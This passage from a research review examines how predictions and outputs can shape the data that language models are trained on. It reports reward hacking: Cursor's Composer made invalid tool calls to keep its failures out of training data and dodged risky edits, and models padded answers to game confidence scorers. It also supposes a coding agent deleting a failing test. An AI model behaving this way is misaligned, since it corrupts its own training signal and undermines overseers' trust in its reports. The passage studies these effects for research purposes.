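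Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and training gave the predictor credit for its effect on the decision maker's choice. Without competition, the predictor became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy measures and the decision maker's results kept improving.

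In one version, the predictor competed against an identical copy of itself. The copies always tied, so neither gained by steering the outcome, and the training signal was almost the same as if predictions had no influence. In another version, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two different predictions from the same model. This removed previously learned manipulation faster and more completely than taking away the incentive alone. Hudson suspects that this method led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions.

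The experiments support the method in a case where the designer put the incentive into training and knew where it was. They also give some evidence about predictors that disagree, since disagreement did not lead to dishonesty in the version with two different predictions. The theorems don't yet cover predictors with different information, and Hudson names closing that gap and testing in more realistic environments as the main directions for further work.

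### Influence without an incentive

Hudson notes that a predictor could have an incentive to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to do so. The model might search among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or it might learn to do this on historical data and continue in situations where its predictions affect the outcome. Developers might also use training methods other than gradient descent, or select models by competition, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

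But predictions can have large effects without any such incentive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death. A model that predicts readmission may instead prompt extra care that prevents it. These responses make the mortality model look more accurate than it should and the readmission model less accurate, even if both were trained the same way.

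In the bank-run illustration, a forecaster that exploited its influence would be poorly calibrated, since runs would follow only 70% of the forecasts that gave them an 83% chance. But an ordinary overconfident forecaster could show the same pattern. Calibration would also not reveal a forecaster that chose among several accurate predictions, as in the example with three fixed points.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how people respond to a supposed AI prediction when no algorithm is making one. They ran four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants, based on the philosophical puzzle Newcomb's paradox. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that their choice could no longer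 change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B.

In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39. Predictions from human experts also had this effect. In a third study, 303 people considered everyday scenarios such as a job search. They made the equivalent choice in 27% of cases with an AI prediction, 37% with a human expert's prediction and 11% with no prediction.

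The fourth study tested whether arbitrary predictions could come true. Each of 201 participants played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only box B, and for the rest, it always predicted both boxes. The share of predictions that matched people's choices rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed.

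Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the whole increase came from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. For that group, box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had a reason to switch even without believing in the AI. The study had no random-generator group to separate this learning from belief in the AI. Belief may still have played a part, since 31% of the group with the empty box took only box B in the last round, twice the share in the second study's random condition. People in the other group did not shift toward taking both boxes, though it would have paid them $4 instead of $3.

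## Language models that predict and act

Developers train a language model to predict text, and people then act on the text it writes. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that this already makes the model an unusual kind of active inference agent. They expect language models to start reducing prediction error by acting on the world, as well as by learning, if the effects of their outputs return quickly enough as training data.

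### The missing half of the loop

In this comparison, training corresponds to perception and a model's outputs to actions. The outputs appear on web pages, give people plans to carry out, control other software and influence how readers think. Some of these effects show up in text that developers use to train later models.

An animal sees the result of a movement at once, but in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and the new training data showed little of the previous model's effects. Kulveit and colleagues think this feedback would have to be faster and stronger, and successive models similar enough to identify with one another, for prediction error alone to produce a drive to modify the world. Under those conditions, they expect the drive to emerge even if nobody tried to make the models more agentic. They also expect the models to learn more about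 themselves, much as someone watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand.

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue instead that generative AI and living organisms differ fundamentally. The group includes Friston and Clark from the dark room dialogue. Organisms learn their models by acting purposefully and predicting the results, and they must control those results to stay alive. On this view, models that learn passively lack the basis for genuine understanding. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as feedback gets faster.

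A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), takes a position between the two. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on what "delete" means. But this feedback arrives mostly as text the model receives while it works, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers train it on a record of the interaction. The agent also can't die or hurt itself. According to the survey, there was no known test of whether acting changes how a model represents the world.

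This dispute is mostly about understanding, but a system needs much less than that to have an incentive to control the world. SMiRL's Tetris agent has no body and nothing at stake, yet its training rewards actions for making later boards familiar. Faster feedback alone does not reward a language model's outputs for their effect on what it sees later, just as weekly retraining alone does not reward the news recommender's choices in that way.

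### Three routes from outputs to training data

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for developers to close the loop, each faster than the one before:

- A model's published text could remain in the next model's training set.
- Developers could fine-tune later versions on conversations with users.
- They could update the model continuously, using its outputs and people's responses as the training signal.

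When published text returns as training data, the new model is trained to give high probability to words that an older model may have written. Suppose human text carries 3 bits of surprise per word for the new model and its predecessor's text carries 2. If the predecessor's share of the data rises from zero to 30%, average surprise falls from 3 bits to 2.7, although the new model predicts neither kind of text any better. This drop doesn't reinforce the predecessor's behavior, because its training is over. Training data could therefore become more uniform even if no model has learned to make it more uniform. An incentive to write predictable text would arise if a developer trained several lines of models over many generations and kept the line with the lowest prediction error.

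Developers can train a language model to reproduce good replies from past conversations, which rewards it for predicting text that already exists. They can also reward the model when users approve of its replies. Neither method rewards the model for making users easier to predict.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already uses the third route commercially. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next update. They say most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labelers, and release new models only every few months.

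In one example of the reward, the model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model should show one only when p is above 25%. A programmer who accepts 95% of suggestions and one who rejects 95% are equally predictable, since the entropy of the response is 0.29 bits in both cases. But the model receives an average of 0.70 per suggestion from the first programmer and nothing from the second, because its best choice there is to show no suggestions.

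The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which can raise the acceptance rate even if programmers are no more predictable than before.

Cursor's model could still have an incentive to make programmers predictable. Its actual reward is more complicated than the example and accounts for how one suggestion can lead to others elsewhere in the code. If a suggestion gets credit for later acceptances, the model could gain by steering programmers toward repetitive code that is easy to complete. The reward would still come from acceptances, though, and predictability would only be a means to get them.

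Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from user interactions into rewards, and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison run with live users, the improved model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

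Composer also learned to affect its own training data. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data. This probably happened because training made failed attempts with valid calls less likely but didn't do the same for invalid calls. The model also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both rewards.

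These cases resemble the SMiRL agents that ended their episodes early to avoid further losses. They are good evidence that a model updated from live use can learn to influence which data are used to update it, but the model was avoiding penalties, not surprise. Cursor has therefore largely closed the feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues described, but it uses a reward for usefulness, while their argument requires prediction error.

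### Rewarding a model for confidence

The closest counterpart to SMiRL in language models is training that rewards a model for being confident in its own answers. Before writing each token, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If x is a question and y is an answer of n tokens, one possible reward is the average log probability of the answer:

r = (1/n) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

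This reward has the same form as SMiRL's log p(s), with a token in place of a state. But π is both the policy that chooses the token and the model that scores it. Another reward is the negative of the average entropy of the model's predictions. This reward is highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step.

Several groups reported in 2025 that such rewards improve reasoning without any correct answers to learn from. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, 2025) and Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, 2025) both used negative entropy as the reward. The second group's 7-billion-parameter model did as well as or better than models trained by standard methods on 60,000 labeled examples.

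Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's predictions. Their method, Intuitor, samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a 3-billion-parameter model after training on 7,500 math problems with different rewards.

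| Reward | School math (GSM8K) | Harder math (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Reasoning about code (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Matching the correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching the model's most frequent answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding confidence worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers on math, and better on code. But some of the gains came from the model learning to respond in the expected way. A smaller model's score on school math rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, largely because it had at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute most of the early improvement in their experiments to better instruction-following. They found little benefit for models already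 trained to follow instructions.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful improvement within just 10 training steps. Agarwal and colleagues improved a larger model by lowering its entropy as it answered, without changing its parameters. Both results suggest that rewarding confidence mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain this as sharpening. Suppose a model gives its most frequent answer 60% of the time, and each update doubles the odds of that answer. After three updates, the answer's probability rises to 75%, 86% and then 92%, whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if the most frequent answer stays the same and training keeps making it more likely, its probability approaches 100%.

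They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. But training on any one of six problems where the most confident answers were mostly wrong still led the model to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

### How confidence training collapses

With longer training, the reward usually keeps rising while accuracy falls. He et al. compared five rewards on about 17,000 math problems and found that performance eventually got worse under nearly all settings. Even with the most stable settings they could find, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

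The form of the collapse depends on how the reward treats length. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favors short answers, because each extra token can only lower the product. Averaging removes this penalty on length, but a model can then raise its score by adding text that is easy to predict. If an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5 bits, adding 300 repetitive tokens at 0.1 bits each lowers the average to 0.2 bits.

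When Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained their smaller model to minimize entropy, it produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates. Training for self-certainty was more stable, unless a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. In that setup, around the 100th update, the model being trained learned to append another, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this.

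Zhang and colleagues had less success. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model and two others on the same 7,500 problems, using self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which tend to appear where a model is uncertain and about to reconsider. Penalizing uncertainty may therefore remove steps that reasoning needs. Zhao, Kang and colleagues reported stable training beyond 20 steps with similar settings, so training length alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

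Later methods use confidence more cautiously. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) rewards an answer only if several comparisons of certainty support it. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) warns that self-certainty can reinforce mistaken reasoning, and gives self-certainty less weight when the reasoning is poorly grounded.

Sometimes a model gives the same answer to every problem. The reward doesn't require this, since a model could be just as confident while giving a different answer to each. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation of why this happens when training rewards a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. Ding and colleagues had found such training stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. Ding argues that this is because the problems share parameters, so with 1,000 problems, anything specific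 to one gets a thousandth of the training signal, while a general tendency toward a particular answer is reinforced by all of them.

In a simplified model with two possible answers, Ding estimates the number of problems at which collapse begins as

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

Here δ is the size of the random lean at the start, and λ is how strongly the lean affects each problem. F(a) is how fast a problem with initial confidence a sharpens on its own, and F* is the highest possible speed. If the model starts by giving its preferred answer 62% of the time, with δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, collapse begins at about 900 problems. Doubling λ lowers that number to about 220. If the model samples three answers per problem and starts above 79% confidence, a small lean dies out no matter how many problems there are.

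In a small neural network, removing the shared lean prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which strongly supports the mechanism. The formula is less reliable for forecasting, because predictions based on the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse. When Ding rewarded the network for varying its answers across problems, the collapse took a different shared form and accuracy still suffered.

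### A predictable page and a predictable world

A model trained for confidence controls the text it is writing, and each token becomes part of the input for the next one. The reward covers the whole answer, so training favors early tokens that make later ones easy to predict. A model that falls into a repetitive loop is in effect doing the same thing as a surprise-minimizing agent that stays in a dark room because nothing unexpected happens there.

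Training a language model to give more predictable answers doesn't make anything outside the model more predictable. The question and its correct answer stay the same, and no event can show that a confident answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and a wrong answer the other 70%. If training raises the wrong answer's share to 99%, the entropy of the model's answers falls from 0.88 bits to 0.08, and its accuracy falls from 30% to 1%.

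Other training methods have the opposite limitation, because the model can't change the text that surprises it. He and colleagues, for example, describe reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of existing text, sometimes after it has reasoned about what should follow. By contrast, a SMiRL agent's surroundings can surprise it, and its actions can change them.

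A language model could also learn to remove sources of surprise if developers rewarded it for confidence in its own text across a whole session of work with tools. Suppose a coding agent runs a test that fails at random, and it is less confident about what to write after each failure. Deleting the test would make its later text more confident, so the reward would reinforce the deletion, even if the project needed the test. A reward for predicting the tools' outputs would have the same effect more directly.

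### Testing for a preference for predictability

None of these studies measured whether a model makes its users or surroundings more predictable. Cursor's figures measure whether people accept or keep the model's work, and the confidence experiments measure answers to fixed questions.

A direct test could give a coding agent two tools that do the same job equally well. One would always return the same confirmation message, and the other would return one of eight equally likely messages. The varying message would add 3 bits of surprise per call that learning cannot remove, but it wouldn't affect the task. An agent trained only for success should have no reason to prefer either tool.

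The agent might still prefer the constant tool because it learned from people who like reliable tools, so researchers would need to compare its choices before and after the training they want to test. They could also make the constant tool slightly worse at the job to see how much success the agent gives up for predictability.

Choosing the quiet tool would show only that the agent avoids randomness. To test whether it also removes randomness, another version could offer only the varying tool, with a setting that fixes its message. Researchers should also run the test on an agent explicitly rewarded for predictable tool outputs. If that agent showed no preference, the test would be too weak for a negative result in other agents to mean much.

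A user study could follow the plan suggested for recommenders. Two groups would use assistants that differ only in whether a reply gets credit for how the rest of the conversation goes. Both groups would then write about the same topics without help, and a separate model trained on neither group's data would measure how predictable their writing was. People may pick up phrases from any assistant, so the evidence of an incentive would be a larger rise in predictability in the group whose assistant got credit for later turns.
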